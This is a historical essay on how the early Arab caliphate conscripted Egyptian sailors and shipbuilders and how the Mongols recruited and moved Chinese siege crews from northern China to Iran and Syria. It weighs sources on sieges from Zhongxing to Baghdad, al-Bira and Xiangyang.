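The government drafted the Egyptian sailors, and many went to some trouble to get out of serving. Because they were paid, Krueger does not class their service as forced labour. Weapons and Warfare, by contrast, describes medieval oarsmen, with very few exceptions, as paid volunteers.

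People with money could avoid service by paying the authorities to hire a replacement or by paying a substitute directly. The service gradually came to look like a tax. In a demand from about 714, the government asks for two and a half sailors, including their wages and maintenance, which makes sense only if a community could pay part of the cost of a sailor. In another document, three village officials declare that they have not paid their contribution for sailors going to Africa, at three gold coins each, because they cannot afford it.

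In the 670s, caulkers fled from the ships on the island opposite Fustat. A high official sent a circular to every pagarch, or district head, in the Thebaid, ordering them to send any caulker found in their districts back to Babylon "in shackles". The pagarch Papas also received an order to list all the strangers in his district and fine them three gold coins each. Some of them may have been fugitives from the fleet.

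The pagarchs often delayed as long as they dared. In another letter to Papas, Platon wrote "May he taste water!", hoping that the duke would drown.

Later governors relied more on paperwork. Qurra ibn Sharik, who governed Egypt from 709 to 714, told the pagarch Basileios to record everyone sent to the ships or the arsenals and to demand guarantee declarations, in which a third party promised to pay for a replacement if a conscript deserted. Sometimes a whole village gave the guarantee, so a runaway's neighbours had a reason to stop him. An account book from about 704–705 lists 41 conscripted sailors who had run away. Basileios's district was fairly small, yet in some years it had to provide as many as 90 sailors.

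Service in the fleet was so unpopular that one finance director used the threat of it to frighten monks into paying their taxes, according to the *History of the Patriarchs*, a chronicle of the Egyptian Church.

Unwilling conscripts were more dangerous as sailors than as shipbuilders. In 716–717, during the caliph Sulayman's attack on Constantinople, conscripted sailors on an Egyptian fleet defected to the Byzantines, according to the Byzantine chronicler Theophanes. Arab governors had by then been drafting Egyptians for the fleet for at least forty years, but evidently still could not count on them. Weapons and Warfare's *SHALANDĪ, MID-7TH CENTURY* suggests that Arab commanders saw this danger from the start. In its account, Coptic (Egyptian Christian) builders adapted the galleys to carry more marines because the Arabs did not fully trust their Coptic oarsmen. The ships also seem to have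 had higher sides than Byzantine ones, which made them better fighting platforms. This article is also unsigned, but its explanation fits what the papyri show about the crews.

### Why the old officials stayed

Platon and Papas were both local Christians working for Muslim rulers, who kept such men on because they had few people to replace them. *Christians and Others in the Umayyad State* (Borrut and Donner, 2016) explains that the new rulers lacked skilled staff who knew the land and how taxes were traditionally assessed and collected. So they took on the scribes and clerks of the Byzantine and Persian empires. The work tended to run in families, and non-Muslim administrators and their descendants served the Umayyads for more than a century.

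A tax official's knowledge was hard to replace quickly. He had to know which villages had good land, what they had paid before, who could read the old registers, and which village headmen would lie about a bad harvest. An Arab commander who dismissed him would have had to send out soldiers to find caulkers for the shipyards.

Some non-Muslims rose well above district office to become senior advisers and administrators. Borrut and Donner give John of Damascus, the Christian saint, as the best-known example and stress that he was not unique. They also raise the possibility that the early Umayyads saw themselves as leading a community of "Believers" that might include some Christians and Jews. If so, keeping Christian officials would have seemed less odd to them than it did to later Muslim historians. How long the Umayyads thought this way is an open question.

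The Arabs took a long time to switch the administration to Arabic. The tenth-century historian al-Kindi dates the change in Egypt's government office to 706, more than sixty years after the conquest. This date fits the papyri well. Regular official correspondence in Arabic appears in them only under Qurra, often with a Greek version beside it, and Qurra still wrote to Basileios in Greek.

Muslim pagarchs appear in the first half of the eighth century, and the governors gave them more freedom. Qurra's office decided how much each village in Basileios's district owed the fleet, but two Muslim pagarchs, Ibrahim ibn Yahya and Najid ibn Muslim, themselves divided such demands among their villages. Bruning links this difference to the Muslim pagarchs' closer ties to the central government. By then the government was also organising censuses of people, land and livestock, so it depended less on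 what local officials chose to report.

### From Egypt to Tunis

Around 700 the Arabs used their Egyptian workforce to start a navy at Tunis, a new garrison town. They had taken Carthage in 697–698, and the caliph 'Abd al-Malik wanted an arsenal at Tunis. According to the eleventh-century geographer al-Bakri, the governor of Egypt sent 1,000 Egyptians there to build 100 warships. Most of the workers were presumably Copts.

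The figures are suspiciously round, and al-Bakri wrote more than three centuries later. But the account book that lists the runaway sailors also records wages for skilled workmen sent to North Africa, so the transfer itself is well supported. The first fleet from Tunis reportedly sailed in 704 to attack Sicily or Sardinia, and a storm wrecked it.

The yards also began building new types of ship. Papyri from Mu'awiya's time mention only *karaboi*, galleys with two banks of oars. By about 700 there were also larger two-banked galleys and smaller auxiliary ships with a single bank. Both types have names derived from those of Byzantine ships, but neither is known in Egypt before then. Builders could have copied captured vessels, or shipwrights could have brought the designs from elsewhere. By 750 the Egyptian fleet was fitting its ships with a protective layer against Greek fire, the Byzantines'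 incendiary weapon.

Some non-Arabs eventually joined the conquerors' community. Karim and Mutlaq (2026), in *The Military Contributions of the Mawali in the Arab-Islamic Navy*, emphasise the role of non-Arab Muslims in building and commanding the Umayyad fleet.

The Abbasids, who took Egypt in 750, had much less interest in its navy. They organised a fleet at Alexandria in 754 to carry troops to North Africa, but no other is recorded there for the rest of the century. According to the *History of the Patriarchs*, the al-Rawda arsenal was still in use around 770, when a governor made the Coptic patriarch and all the bishops work there for a year. But Egypt's coast remained a low priority until 853, when the Byzantines devastated the port of Damietta and the caliph al-Mutawakkil ordered the province to rebuild its defences.

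## Learning siegecraft in the middle of a war in northern China

In Egypt the Arabs took over offices that could already find caulkers. The Mongols had no such offices when they attacked Western Xia in 1209, and they gathered their siege specialists group by group during the fighting. According to *The Circulation of Military Technology in the Mongolian Empire* (Allsen 2002), the Mongols' weapons at the start of the thirteenth century were much the same as those steppe peoples had carried since the first centuries AD.

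Most of the evidence for these sieges is in Chinese dynastic histories, and much of it has no proper translation into a European language. Sverdrup (2017), in *The Mongol Conquests*, worked through these histories with a Chinese translator, partly in reaction to popular books in which the Mongols never make a mistake. Army sizes remain largely guesswork.

### The dam at Zhongxing

The Mongols had some success against walls in 1209. In July they entered the frontier city of Wulahai and took it after street fighting. In November they used a feigned retreat to lure the main Western Xia army out of a strong mountain position and defeated it. This opened the road to the capital, Zhongxing, but they had no means of breaking its defences.

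The Mongols began the siege in January 1210 and built a dam to flood the city. After about three months the dam broke, and the water ran into the Mongol camp, which had to move to higher ground. According to a later source, the defenders broke the dam, but Sverdrup thinks it was probably badly built anyway. In the two modern accounts, May calls the flooding successful, while Sverdrup mentions no damage inside the walls.

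The ruler, Li Anquan, came to terms in April anyway. He had lost his main army, and the Mongols continued the blockade from their new camp. He had asked the Jin for help in December, but the Jin emperor thought it an advantage when his enemies fought each other. The terms were also fairly mild. Li Anquan accepted Chinggis Khan as his overlord and gave him a daughter in marriage, and the Mongols went home. He could have accepted these terms without believing that his walls were about to fall.

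### Datong and the first siege corps

The Jin were a much larger enemy, with a population of about 55 million. When Chinggis Khan attacked them in 1211, he already had with him several Jin officers who had fled to his court in 1208 and urged him to invade. More changed sides during the first campaign.

According to the historian Kate Raphael, the Mongols first needed siege units in this war. She names a Chinese officer, Zhang Badu, as the supervisor of their siege machines in 1211. His successor, Xue Talahai, commanded both the siege machines and the navy.

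Even with Zhang's machines, however many there were, the Mongols failed to take Datong, a strongly fortified city west of the Jin capital. In 1211 its garrison had marched out and lost a battle, but the Mongols made no attempt on the city. When they came back in October 1212, it had a strong garrison again. Chinggis Khan broke off the siege to ambush a relief army, destroyed it, and then resumed the siege. He withdrew after a stray arrow hit him. According to Desmond Martin, an earlier historian of these wars, he was directing a costly assault at the time. The Mongols could by now beat Jin armies in the open, but a well-defended city could still stop them.

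Chinggis Khan then set up a specialist siege corps, probably in the summer of 1213. It had 500 men, almost all of them Chinese or Khitans, a people who had ruled much of northern China before the Jin. Their commander, Anmuhai, was a Mongol. The defector Guo Baoyu was also connected with the corps in some way. Sverdrup sees the corps as a direct response to the failure at Datong, which is plausible, although the date is an estimate.

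If the five hundred men pulled the ropes themselves, they could have worked only two of the largest Chinese traction trebuchets, or ten of the fifty-man machines. It seems more likely that they built and aimed the engines while prisoners or conscripts pulled.

Raphael holds that the Mongols recruited their siege crews from conquered peoples and did not train their own men. Anmuhai was a Mongol in charge of engineers, but this does not contradict Raphael's claim, because his men were already experts. Sverdrup describes him as their commander, not their teacher. Even if he did drill them, he was not turning Mongol horsemen into engineers, and he may well have learned more from his men than they learned from him.

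Later evidence also supports Raphael. In the 1250s, forty years after the first siege units, the Mongol ruler Möngke was still conscripting blacksmiths, carpenters and gunpowder makers in northern China. The Mongols would have had less need for these conscripts if they had been training many of their own people. Her claim is weaker for commanders, because Anmuhai and the generals who used his corps presumably learned enough to judge where to put the engines and how long to keep shooting.

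### Smaller cities

In the campaign of 1213–1214, several Mongol columns rode through the Jin provinces as far as the coast of Shandong. The *Yuan shi*, the official history of the Yuan dynasty, lists many cities they took. Sverdrup thinks that most of these submitted in name only and made just a token payment, and that the Mongols took only a few by siege. The table gives some of the clearer cases from the whole war, following the same account.

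| Place | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou | 1211 | storm | fell |
| Liaoyang | early 1212 | pretended retreat, then a night attack on the gates | fell |
| Zhuozhou | late 1213 | siege of 20 days | fell |
| Mizhou | winter 1213–1214 | siege | fell |
| Jin northern capital, modern Ningcheng | 1215 | failed storm, then a trick with an intercepted letter and seal | fell |
| Dongping | 1215–1216 | stopping the river upstream | held out |
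| Taiping | January 1233 | 3,000 men entering above an unguarded cliff | fell |

If the siege corps was formed in 1213, as estimated, Fuzhou and Liaoyang fell before it existed. Tricks and surprise attacks had worked for the Mongols from the beginning, so the fall of a smaller city does not by itself show that they had learned siegecraft. Zhuozhou and Mizhou are better evidence, because the Mongols stayed outside these defended cities until they got in. But no source records what the engineers did at either place, and neither city was necessarily as strong as Datong.

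At Dongping, the Mongols again tried to use water. One of their two commanders, Shi Tianni, came from a Chinese family that had gone over to them in 1213. This time they stopped the river above the city, apparently without flooding themselves, but the defenders held out. This may be a sign of better hydraulic engineering than at Zhongxing, though cutting off a river is a different task from diverting one into a city.

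The Mongols attacked Ningjiang, a city in Manchuria, in 1214. They supposedly offered to leave in return for 10,000 swallows and 1,000 cats, then tied burning wool to the animals' tails and let them return home. Sverdrup suggests that the tale may have grown out of a real fire started by siege engines. If so, the story is weak evidence that the Mongols had incendiary weapons by then.

### The fall of Zhongdu

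Zhongdu, the Jin capital, stood where Beijing is now. Its walls were 18 km long and 13 metres high, with 900 towers and three moats. Four large forts stood outside the walls, each with 4,000 soldiers and an underground passage to the city. Another 20,000 men formed the main garrison inside the city.

Chinggis Khan tried to storm Zhongdu, the Jin capital, in April 1214. His men got through the defences on one side, but Jin troops stopped them in the streets, cut off their retreat and trapped them among fires. Many died trying to get out. The Jin may have let them in on purpose. During a second assault, soldiers from the forts outside the city attacked the Mongols from behind, and Chinggis Khan gave up.

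The siege corps had probably existed for less than a year, and it apparently made no difference to the assault. Sverdrup describes men charging the city but mentions neither engines nor mining. Disease then broke out in the Mongol camp. The Jin, who doubted the loyalty of their own troops, bought peace with 3,000 horses, gold, silk and a princess.

Some sources add that Chinggis Khan had all his prisoners killed before he went back north. According to Sverdrup, this may have been how the Mongols usually disposed of people they had rounded up for siege work and other labour. If so, they treated diggers and haulers as replaceable and kept only people with rarer skills.

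The Jin court then made Zhongdu much easier to take. In August 1214 the emperor moved to Kaifeng, south of the Yellow River, and a large part of the garrison left too. On the way, Jin officers tried to disarm 2,000 Khitan soldiers and executed their commander when they refused. The Khitans fought their way back north and joined the Mongols. Chinggis Khan regarded the move to Kaifeng as a breach of the peace and sent an army to blockade Zhongdu that autumn.

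Many of its leaders were Khitan and Chinese officers who had served the Jin. Sverdrup thinks it possible that no Mongol troops took part at first. In the spring of 1215 the Jin sent a relief army of reportedly 39,000 men in two columns, with a large supply convoy. Shimo Mingan, a Jin envoy who had changed sides after a mission to Chinggis Khan in 1211, helped defeat the first column, whose general was reportedly drunk, and then beat the second.

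One of the city's two commanders killed himself and the other fled. The remaining officers surrendered to Shimo Mingan on 1 June 1215, after an eight-month blockade.

This was the first major city to fall to the Mongols, and engineers had little to do with it. Sverdrup goes further and says the Mongols took every major Chinese city they won by blockade. But this blockade depended on troops and officers who had come over from the Jin. In 1214 the Mongols had attacked the city, fallen ill and left within months. A year later they could keep an army around it through the winter and destroy the convoys meant to feed it, and the defectors did much of this work. This fits the definition of an acquired capability fairly well, although the Mongols gained mostly manpower and local leadership, and little siege engineering in the narrow sense.

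### Why the Mongols kept foreign units whole

The Mongols needed a way to use all these people without making them into horse archers. May explains that they kept units from settled countries separate from their own formations. Foreign soldiers who could ride and shoot like nomads could join the Mongol units. Others stayed in their own units and fought as they always had, but the Mongols organised them decimally, like the rest of the army, with ten men in the smallest unit, ten of those units in a hundred, and so on up to a thousand and beyond.

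During the Jin war the Mongols gained heavy cavalry of Khitans and Jurchens, Chinese infantry, and the *paojun*, the artillerymen who worked the catapults. The infantry sometimes fought in the open as well as at sieges. Some of the artillerymen were prisoners, but the Mongols recruited others, and many joined because they were unhappy with Jin rule.

May also argues that a Mongol general combined different kinds of unit for a campaign, and that each unit kept its own character. May rejects the common claim that every Mongol unit was 60% light and 40% heavy cavalry. Those proportions come from descriptions of the armies of the Jin and the Khitans' earlier Liao dynasty.

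This arrangement suited siege work particularly well. A large trebuchet crew was useful only if its members had practised pulling together, and dividing them among companies of horsemen would have wasted that practice. A Mongol general could also give the crew's officer a target without knowing how to tune the sling himself.

Jinzhou, near the coast between Zhongdu and Manchuria, is a good example. The Zhang family, which held the city, had submitted to the Mongols and then rebelled in 1215. Muqali, the general to whom Chinggis Khan later left the war in China, beat the rebels in the field and took the city the next year. His prisoners included the Black Army, a complete force of 12,000 men. Muqali kept the force together, and Shimo Yexian, one of his officers, took command of it.

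Command of some units stayed in the same family. When Shi Tianni died in 1225, his younger brother took over his position, and the son of Liu Bolin, another officer who had left the Jin, inherited his father's. Sverdrup estimates that Muqali began his main campaigns with about 20,000 Mongols, 20,000 Khitans and Jurchens, and 20,000 Chinese, so about two thirds of his army came from peoples the Jin had ruled.

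A unit that kept its own leader and habits could also leave together, as the Jinzhou rebels had done. Guo Yongan, a rebel from Shandong who had submitted to the Mongols, occupied the city of Xuzhou in 1232 without their permission. The Mongol commander Alci complained that Guo was "a man who makes frequent surrenders" and sent troops to take his cities. Guo defeated them and went over to the Jin.

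Muqali's mixed army was good at winning territory north of the Huang River, but it never got into the Jin heartland to the south. Muqali died in 1223, and his son and grandson did no better there. The Jin now had effective generals, many well-fortified cities, and the river in front of them. The war turned back in the Mongols' favor only when their main army returned in 1230.

### Kaifeng and Luoyang

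In the spring of 1232 the Mongol general Sübe'etei attacked Kaifeng. He had stone-throwing engines and a large Chinese contingent, neither of which Chinggis Khan had brought to Zhongxing. The defenders also had engines, as well as gunpowder weapons. The Mongols tried to break in for a little over two weeks and failed. On 29 April the Jin emperor sent out gold and silk and asked for peace.

This siege is probably the best test of what the Mongols had learned about attacking walls. After twenty years of recruiting specialists, they could bombard the strongest city in the country but still could not force their way in.

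Sübe'etei pulled back to the west, drafted more Chinese into his army and kept blockading Kaifeng. In June an epidemic broke out in the crowded city and reportedly killed 900,000 people in 28 days. The number looks far too high, but the disease clearly did more harm to the defenders than the siege engines had. Peace talks ended in July, when two Jin officers and their men killed the Mongol envoy and his party.

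In August three Jin forces tried to break the blockade. No general had authority over the others. One commander ignored advice to camp behind a gully and wait, and Sübe'etei caught and scattered his army. Another then fled back into Kaifeng at night, leaving his supplies behind.

The Mongols meanwhile had trouble at Luoyang, further west. Its commander, Qiang Shen, had only about 2,500 soldiers left, half of them sick, wounded, very young or very old. He had silk clothes torn up for banners to make the garrison look bigger. He also invented what the Jin history calls an "arresting trebuchet", which a few men could use to throw large stones more than 100 paces. According to that history it never missed, which is hard to believe. The Mongols attacked for a couple of weeks, withdrew, and came back with a larger force, but Luoyang was still holding out at the end of the year. Defenders could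 also learn during a war, and Qiang Shen had Jin engineers and engines from the same tradition the Mongols were drawing on.

By the winter Kaifeng was running out of food. In February 1233 the emperor left with part of the garrison, crossed the Huang River and tried to take Weizhou from the Mongols. His general had not prepared siege equipment, not even ladders. After three days of failed attacks the Jin retreated, and the Mongols routed them on the way back. Even an army from a state with a long tradition of siege engineering could evidently fail in a siege as badly as steppe horsemen if nobody had arranged for the equipment to be built.

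Cui Li, a Jin officer, then surrendered Kaifeng in the spring of 1233. The Mongols thus took the city through hunger, disease, the defeat of the relief armies and Cui Li's defection. Engineers may have helped indirectly, since a garrison defending its walls against bombardment cannot easily go out to look for food. This effect is hard to measure, and the city had already survived the heaviest bombardment.

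The evidence of expert work is better at some smaller forts. Li Shouxian, an officer in Mongol service, attacked the mountain fortress of Taiping in January 1233 by sending 3,000 picked men in at an unguarded point above a steep cliff. Within twenty more days he had taken several more strongholds in the region. This took climbing and good scouting rather than engines, and a steppe army would have had trouble supplying that sort of local skill from its own ranks.

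### Caizhou and the Song army

The Jin emperor made his last stand at Caizhou, in the south of what remained of his state. The Mongols besieged the city from December 1233, this time with the Song as allies. The Jin had driven the Song out of northern China a century earlier, and the Song now sent about 20,000 soldiers. The city fell on 9 February 1234. The emperor had just given up the throne and killed himself, and his successor died the same day.

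Caizhou is the least useful of these sieges for judging what the Mongols had learned. The Jin had lost both their capitals and most of their army before the siege began, so the city had little hope of relief. The Song troops also had their own experience of siege warfare and served under their own general. They were allies, like the Turks who fought beside Heraclius, and the Mongols could not keep their help. Later in 1234 the Song sent an army north to take Kaifeng and Luoyang for themselves.

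## Moving Chinese siege crews to western Asia

Unlike the Song troops at Caizhou, who served their own emperor, the Chinese and Khitan siege crews belonged to the Mongol army, which could send them anywhere. It had already sent some of them west in 1219, when Chinggis Khan left the Jin war to Muqali and attacked Khwarazm, an empire that covered much of Central Asia and Iran. These crews had to work thousands of kilometres from home, against unfamiliar walls. They were also getting older, and the Mongols would have to keep finding replacements unless others learned their trade.

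### The Khwarazm campaign

The historian John Masson Smith writes in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* that Chinggis Khan had a *tümen* of artillerists, nominally 10,000 men, for this war. The figure comes from Juzjani, who wrote a chronicle in Delhi some forty years later. The siege corps had 500 men in 1213, so it would have grown twentyfold in six years. That seems unlikely, unless Juzjani counted everyone who hauled timber or pulled a rope.

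Traction trebuchets were fairly easy to move, because crews could leave most of the machine behind. Plano Carpini, a papal envoy who visited the Mongols in the 1240s, wrote that every soldier had to own ropes for hauling engines. Smith concludes that the Mongols built and operated some kinds of engine themselves, while Chinese artillerists built and operated the best ones. This qualifies Raphael's claim that the Mongols did not train their own men, since ordinary horsemen apparently learned to pull the ropes, even if others aimed the engines.

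The conquered cities supplied the rest of the labour. At Bukhara the Mongols drove the townspeople against the citadel and filled its moat, partly with bodies. They then took the young and fit men to help attack Samarkand and Dabusiya.

The most famous counts of Mongol siege engines come from the siege of Nishapur, in north-eastern Iran. A Mongol force attacked the city late in 1220 but left after an arrow killed its commander, Toghachar, a son-in-law of Chinggis Khan. Tolui, one of Chinggis Khan's sons, brought a larger army and a siege train the next spring. In one version he had 3,000 ballistas (large mounted crossbows), 300 catapults, 700 machines for throwing naft, 4,000 ladders and 2,500 loads of stones.

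These numbers are doubtful. Juvaini, a Persian official who served the Mongols and wrote a history of their conquests, also lists 3,000 crossbows and 300 stone-throwers at Nishapur, but assigns them to the defenders. Somebody may have moved the figures from one side to the other. They are also too large to be practical, since 300 traction trebuchets with fifty men each would have needed 15,000 people on the ropes. Juvaini's own numbers are unreliable too. He put the whole Mongol army at 700,000, while Inventaire's *Tarikh-i Jahangushay-i Juvaini* mentions other accounts that range from 105,000 to 130,000.

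Juvaini's description of the siege is more useful than the totals. The Mongols carried stones from several days' march away, although the land around Nishapur was stony, and used fewer than a tenth of them. Fighting began on Wednesday 7 April 1221. By Friday noon they had filled the moat in several places and breached the wall, and by Saturday night they held all the fortifications. The first force had failed there months before. Tolui had both more men and more engines, so we cannot separate their effects, but someone in his army clearly knew how to organise a siege.

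The Mongols also took engines to Europe. According to May, they seized a bridge at Mohi in Hungary in 1241 under a rolling barrage from their trebuchets. A Russian chronicle describes stones at Chernigov that took four strong men to lift. Historians disagree about how much the engines helped. Pow (2012) argues that the Mongols left Central Europe in 1242 because they could not overcome its fortifications with the men and engines they had. Smith describes the ditches, stockades and earthworks that protected people in Russia and eastern Europe as very vulnerable to methods the Mongols had practised in China and Khwarazm. Both could be right, since Pow's argument is about Central Europe and most of Smith's examples were probably further east.

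### A thousand households

In 1253 Möngke, who now ruled the Mongol empire, sent his brother Hülegü west to deal with what Smith (2007), in *Hülegü Moves West*, calls "unfinished business". Earlier armies had subdued much of northern Iran, but the Isma'ilis there and the Abbasid caliph in Baghdad had held out. The Isma'ilis, a Shi'i community known in Europe as the Assassins, relied on mountain castles for protection.

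For this campaign Möngke had northern China supply a thousand households of catapult men, naft throwers and crossbowmen. Moving whole households made sense if the men were to stay for good. Men who had left their families in China would have wanted to go home, and sons who grew up in Iran could learn the work from their fathers.

The number of machines these people could operate depended on the type. Smith estimates that ten to fifteen men could work a counterweight trebuchet with a range of 167 yards (153 m). Smith also credits Hülegü with about 65 counterweight machines, roughly as many as a thousand men could operate in crews of fifteen. The largest traction machines needed 250 men each, so the same thousand could have operated only four.

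The estimate of 65 is probably too high, because some of the thousand households were there to throw naft or shoot crossbows. The estimate also assumes that the Mongols already had the counterweight trebuchet. Smith thinks they probably acquired it while finishing the conquest of northern China, and identifies the "arresting trebuchet" that Qiang Shen used at Luoyang in 1232 as a counterweight machine because so few men could shoot it. May holds that the Mongols relied on traction machines until they gained access to counterweight ones in the Middle East. A small crew and a large stone suggest a counterweight, though the Jin history is unreliable on this machine. Historians also disagree about whether Hülegü's crews carried gunpowder.

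Hülegü also brought specialists in mountain warfare, the *qayachi*, who came from the Tianshan range in Central Asia and were neither Mongols nor Uyghurs. Late in the thirteenth century the Mongols used them against Kurdish rebels and bandits. According to May, they were still a distinct unit in the late fourteenth century, stationed around Irbil in Iraq. A transplanted unit of specialists could therefore last more than a hundred years, at least if it had regular work and stayed together.

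### Maymun-Diz

In 1256 the Isma'ilis had a new leader, Rukn al-Din Khurshah, whose father, Ala al-Din, had just been murdered. Khurshah was in the castle of Maymun-Diz in northern Iran when Hülegü approached. He played for time for several weeks, sending out a brother, then his chief minister, then an infant son, but did not obey Hülegü's order to dismantle his castles. Weapons and Warfare explains that mild autumn weather let the Mongols converge on him from three directions, and they surrounded the castle.

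Juvaini, who was there, wrote that the first stones from the Mongol trebuchets broke the defenders' own machine and crushed many people under it, and that the crossbow bolts caused such panic that men tried to make shields out of veils. He tended to dramatize, but unlike the writers on Nishapur, he had seen what he described. Khurshah asked for a truce after some days of bombardment, delayed a little longer, and came out on 19 or 20 November.

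The Chinese crews also had a great crossbow, the *kaman-i gav* or "ox's bow". May describes it as a triple bow, far superior to anything of the kind in the west. Juvaini gives its range as 2,500 *gam*. If a *gam* is a pace, the range is nearly two kilometres, which is not credible. Smith notes that the word can also mean a foot, which would make the range 833 yards (762 m), still nearly twice the best recorded shot from such a weapon. Ordinary crossbows of this kind were effective to about 200 yards. Juvaini probably heard an exaggerated figure from someone who was proud of the weapon.

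The siege of Maymun-Diz is good evidence that Chinese siege skills had reached western Asia. Crews from northern China set up their engines on an Iranian mountainside, and within days the Isma'ili leader Khurshah, who had stalled for weeks, asked for terms. The siege is weaker evidence of what the crews could do against the strongest fortresses. Smith judges that other Isma'ili castles in the area, including Alamut, were much stronger and essentially inaccessible, and thinks the Mongols were lucky that Khurshah had not chosen one of them.

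### Baghdad

The caliph warned Hülegü that all of Islam would come to his aid, but Muslim rulers from across Iran joined the Mongols. According to May, these rulers brought their own cavalry, infantry and siege artillery, including counterweight trebuchets.

Engineers helped the Mongols before the siege of Baghdad began. The caliph's cavalry had gone out to meet a Mongol column west of the Tigris. According to Camrea's *Palms Over Baghdad*, Mongol engineers broke the dikes behind the horsemen, and many drowned trying to get back to the city. The Mongols had been less skilled at flooding in 1210, when they flooded their own camp at Zhongxing. Some of the engineers at Baghdad may have been Chinese, although people from the area would have known the canals better.

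The bombardment began on 30 January 1258, and the caliph surrendered on 10 February. May's evidence for the type of engine comes from the Persian scholar Qutb al-Din Shirazi, who reported that stones of up to 100 *mann* struck two of the city's gates. May takes a mann as 3 kg, so the heaviest stones would have weighed 300 kg. The largest Chinese traction trebuchet in the University of Washington's figures threw 57 kg. Even if Shirazi's figure were three times too high, the heaviest stones would still have been far too heavy for a team pulling ropes, so the case for counterweight machines is fairly strong.

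It is less clear who owned those machines. May reads Shirazi's term *Borj-i 'Ajami*, "Persian Towers", as the name of the engines, which would suggest that they belonged to the Muslim allies. But the Ajami Tower was also part of Baghdad's wall, opposite Hülegü's position, so Shirazi may have been naming a target. In that case the heavy stones could have come from Persian engines or, if Smith is right about northern China, from Hülegü's Chinese crews, and both were probably shooting.

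By 1258 the Mongols no longer depended entirely on specialists from China, because rulers who had submitted to them in Iran already had siege engines and people to work them. These rulers were closer to allies than to recruits, but they owed the Mongols service and, unlike the Song, could not easily go home and refuse the next summons.

### Al-Bira and al-Rahba

Al-Bira, on the east bank of the Euphrates, and al-Rahba, further down on the west bank, guarded the crossings into Syria. Al-Bira fell to Hülegü's army in less than two weeks in 1259. The Mamluks took Syria the following year and kept it, and the Ilkhanate failed to retake al-Bira in any of the sieges below. Raphael sees these failures as a sign that Mongol siegecraft had declined.

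| Siege | Mongol army | Engines | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Bira, 1259 | Hülegü's invasion army, no figure | no count | under two weeks | fell |
| Al-Bira, 1264–1265 | one tümen, nominally 10,000 | 17 | up to seven weeks | Mongols fled when a relief army appeared |
| Al-Bira, 1272 | 3,000 to 5,000 at the river, plus the besiegers | several, no count | about two weeks | Mongols fled after losing a battle at the river |
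| Al-Bira, 1275 | 30,000, half of them Mongols | 23 "Frankish" engines | about ten days | Mongols withdrew |
| Al-Rahba, 1312–1313 | no figure | no count | about a month | Mongols withdrew |

Nearly all the details of the three failures at al-Bira come from writers on the Mamluk side. Persian historians in Mongol service hardly mention the border war before 1277, and the one who describes the siege of 1272 says that Baybars, the Mamluk sultan, rode to the rescue with seven companions. The Mamluk writers had good reason to make the defence look heroic. They are more believable on points that were awkward for their own side, such as their report that al-Bira was about to fall in 1272.

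The number of specialists may have fallen over time. A man who was thirty at Maymun-Diz would have been nearly fifty by the siege of 1275, and none of Hülegü's original crews can still have been working in 1312. Whether their sons took over is unknown. The engine counts of 17 and 23 are well below Smith's 65, but Smith was estimating the total for a whole expedition, and even 17 trebuchets seriously threatened a single fort.

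The siege of al-Bira in the winter of 1264–1265 fits this explanation best. The Mongols bombarded the town, filled its moat with wood, and shot pegs with ropes attached so that they could climb the walls. The defenders, including women, dug a tunnel to the moat and set the wood on fire. They held out for weeks, whereas the garrison of 1259 had lasted less than two weeks. Hülegü's Chinese crews, if they were there, made no obvious difference.

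But the Ilkhanate was evidently not short of engineers in general. In 1272, the year of the second failure, Qubilai asked his nephew Abagha, Hülegü's son and successor, to send him two from Iran. He is unlikely to have asked this of a state that had run out of them.

The engines of 1275 also suggest that the Ilkhanate had found other sources of expertise. Berriah (2022), in *Some New Insights regarding Mamluk Siege Artillery (7th–8th/13th–14th centuries)*, identifies the "Frankish" machine as the European bricola, a trebuchet with a counterweight on each side of the arm and a swivelling shaft that let the crew shoot in any direction. Emperor Frederick II had sent several to the Holy Land around 1240. Chroniclers sometimes confused the names of engines, so the identification is uncertain. If it is right, the Ilkhanate was using a recent western design by 1275, and losing its Chinese crews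 may not have left it with worse machines.

**Smaller armies.** Hülegü surrounded Baghdad with a very large force, while a single tümen attacked al-Bira in 1264. Abagha could not send everyone, since he and his father also had to fight the Mongols of the Golden Horde to the north and other Mongol rivals in the east. However, the army of 1275 was three times the size of the one in 1264 and gave up sooner. Bar Hebraeus, a Syrian Christian chronicler, even gives it seven tümens. A larger army needed more food in midwinter, and he reports snow and the death of many horses.

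A shortage of prisoners may have mattered more than a shortage of soldiers. At Bukhara the Mongols could push a whole city's population into the moat. Around the Euphrates, war had emptied most of the towns on both banks, so a besieging army found few people to do the digging and little food to take. This is an inference from the state of the country, and no chronicler gives it as a reason.

In 1259, al-Bira had no ruler like Baybars to send help quickly. From the 1260s he linked the frontier forts to his capital by mounted post, pigeons and bonfires. When he heard in December 1264 that the Mongols were heading for al-Bira, he ordered 4,000 light cavalry there from Syria, and troops left Cairo almost at once. Even so, the relief force did not reach the fort and frighten the Mongols away until about 11 February 1265. Hülegü had died three days earlier, and one modern historian suggests that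 the news may also have reached the besiegers. Baybars then repaired the walls, sent trebuchets and ordered in provisions for ten years, so later armies faced a stronger fort than Hülegü had.

In 1272 a relief army clearly decided the outcome of the siege of al-Bira. The Mongols had built a palisade at a difficult ford and waited behind it with their bows. Baybars sent archers over in boats, his cavalry swam across holding their horses' reins, and they killed the Mongol commander at the ford. The besiegers then fled and left their engines behind. If the fort really was close to falling, their siegecraft was good enough to take it, but the relief army arrived first.

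The approach of a relief army explains less about why the Mongols abandoned the siege of al-Bira in 1275. They left on about the day Baybars set out from Damascus, hundreds of kilometres away, though they knew from experience that he would come. The defenders had damaged some of their siege engines and made night attacks. The Mongol commanders had also learned that the Pervane, the chief minister of Seljuq Anatolia, was in secret contact with Baybars. He had brought his own troops to the siege. The commanders considered killing the Muslim soldiers in their army, but feared that many would escape into al-Bira.

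## How far the counterweight trebuchet decided the siege of Xiangyang

At al-Bira, relief armies kept arriving before the Mongols could get in. Qubilai's army in China had a similar problem at the Song city of Xiangyang, where help came by boat. It took the army years to close the river. Late in 1272, two engineers from the Ilkhanate brought the counterweight trebuchet to the siege, and the city surrendered within a few months.

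The engineers often get the credit for the fall of Xiangyang. How much they deserve depends on how differently the siege would have gone without them.

### Closing the river

Xiangyang stood on the south bank of the river Han, and its twin city, Fancheng, faced it from the north bank. According to Henry Yule, the Victorian editor of *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, the pair commanded the junction of two important routes into southern China, one down the Han and the other from the direction of Beijing. Qubilai's advisers urged him to take both cities before he attacked the rest of the Song. The siege began in the latter part of 1268.

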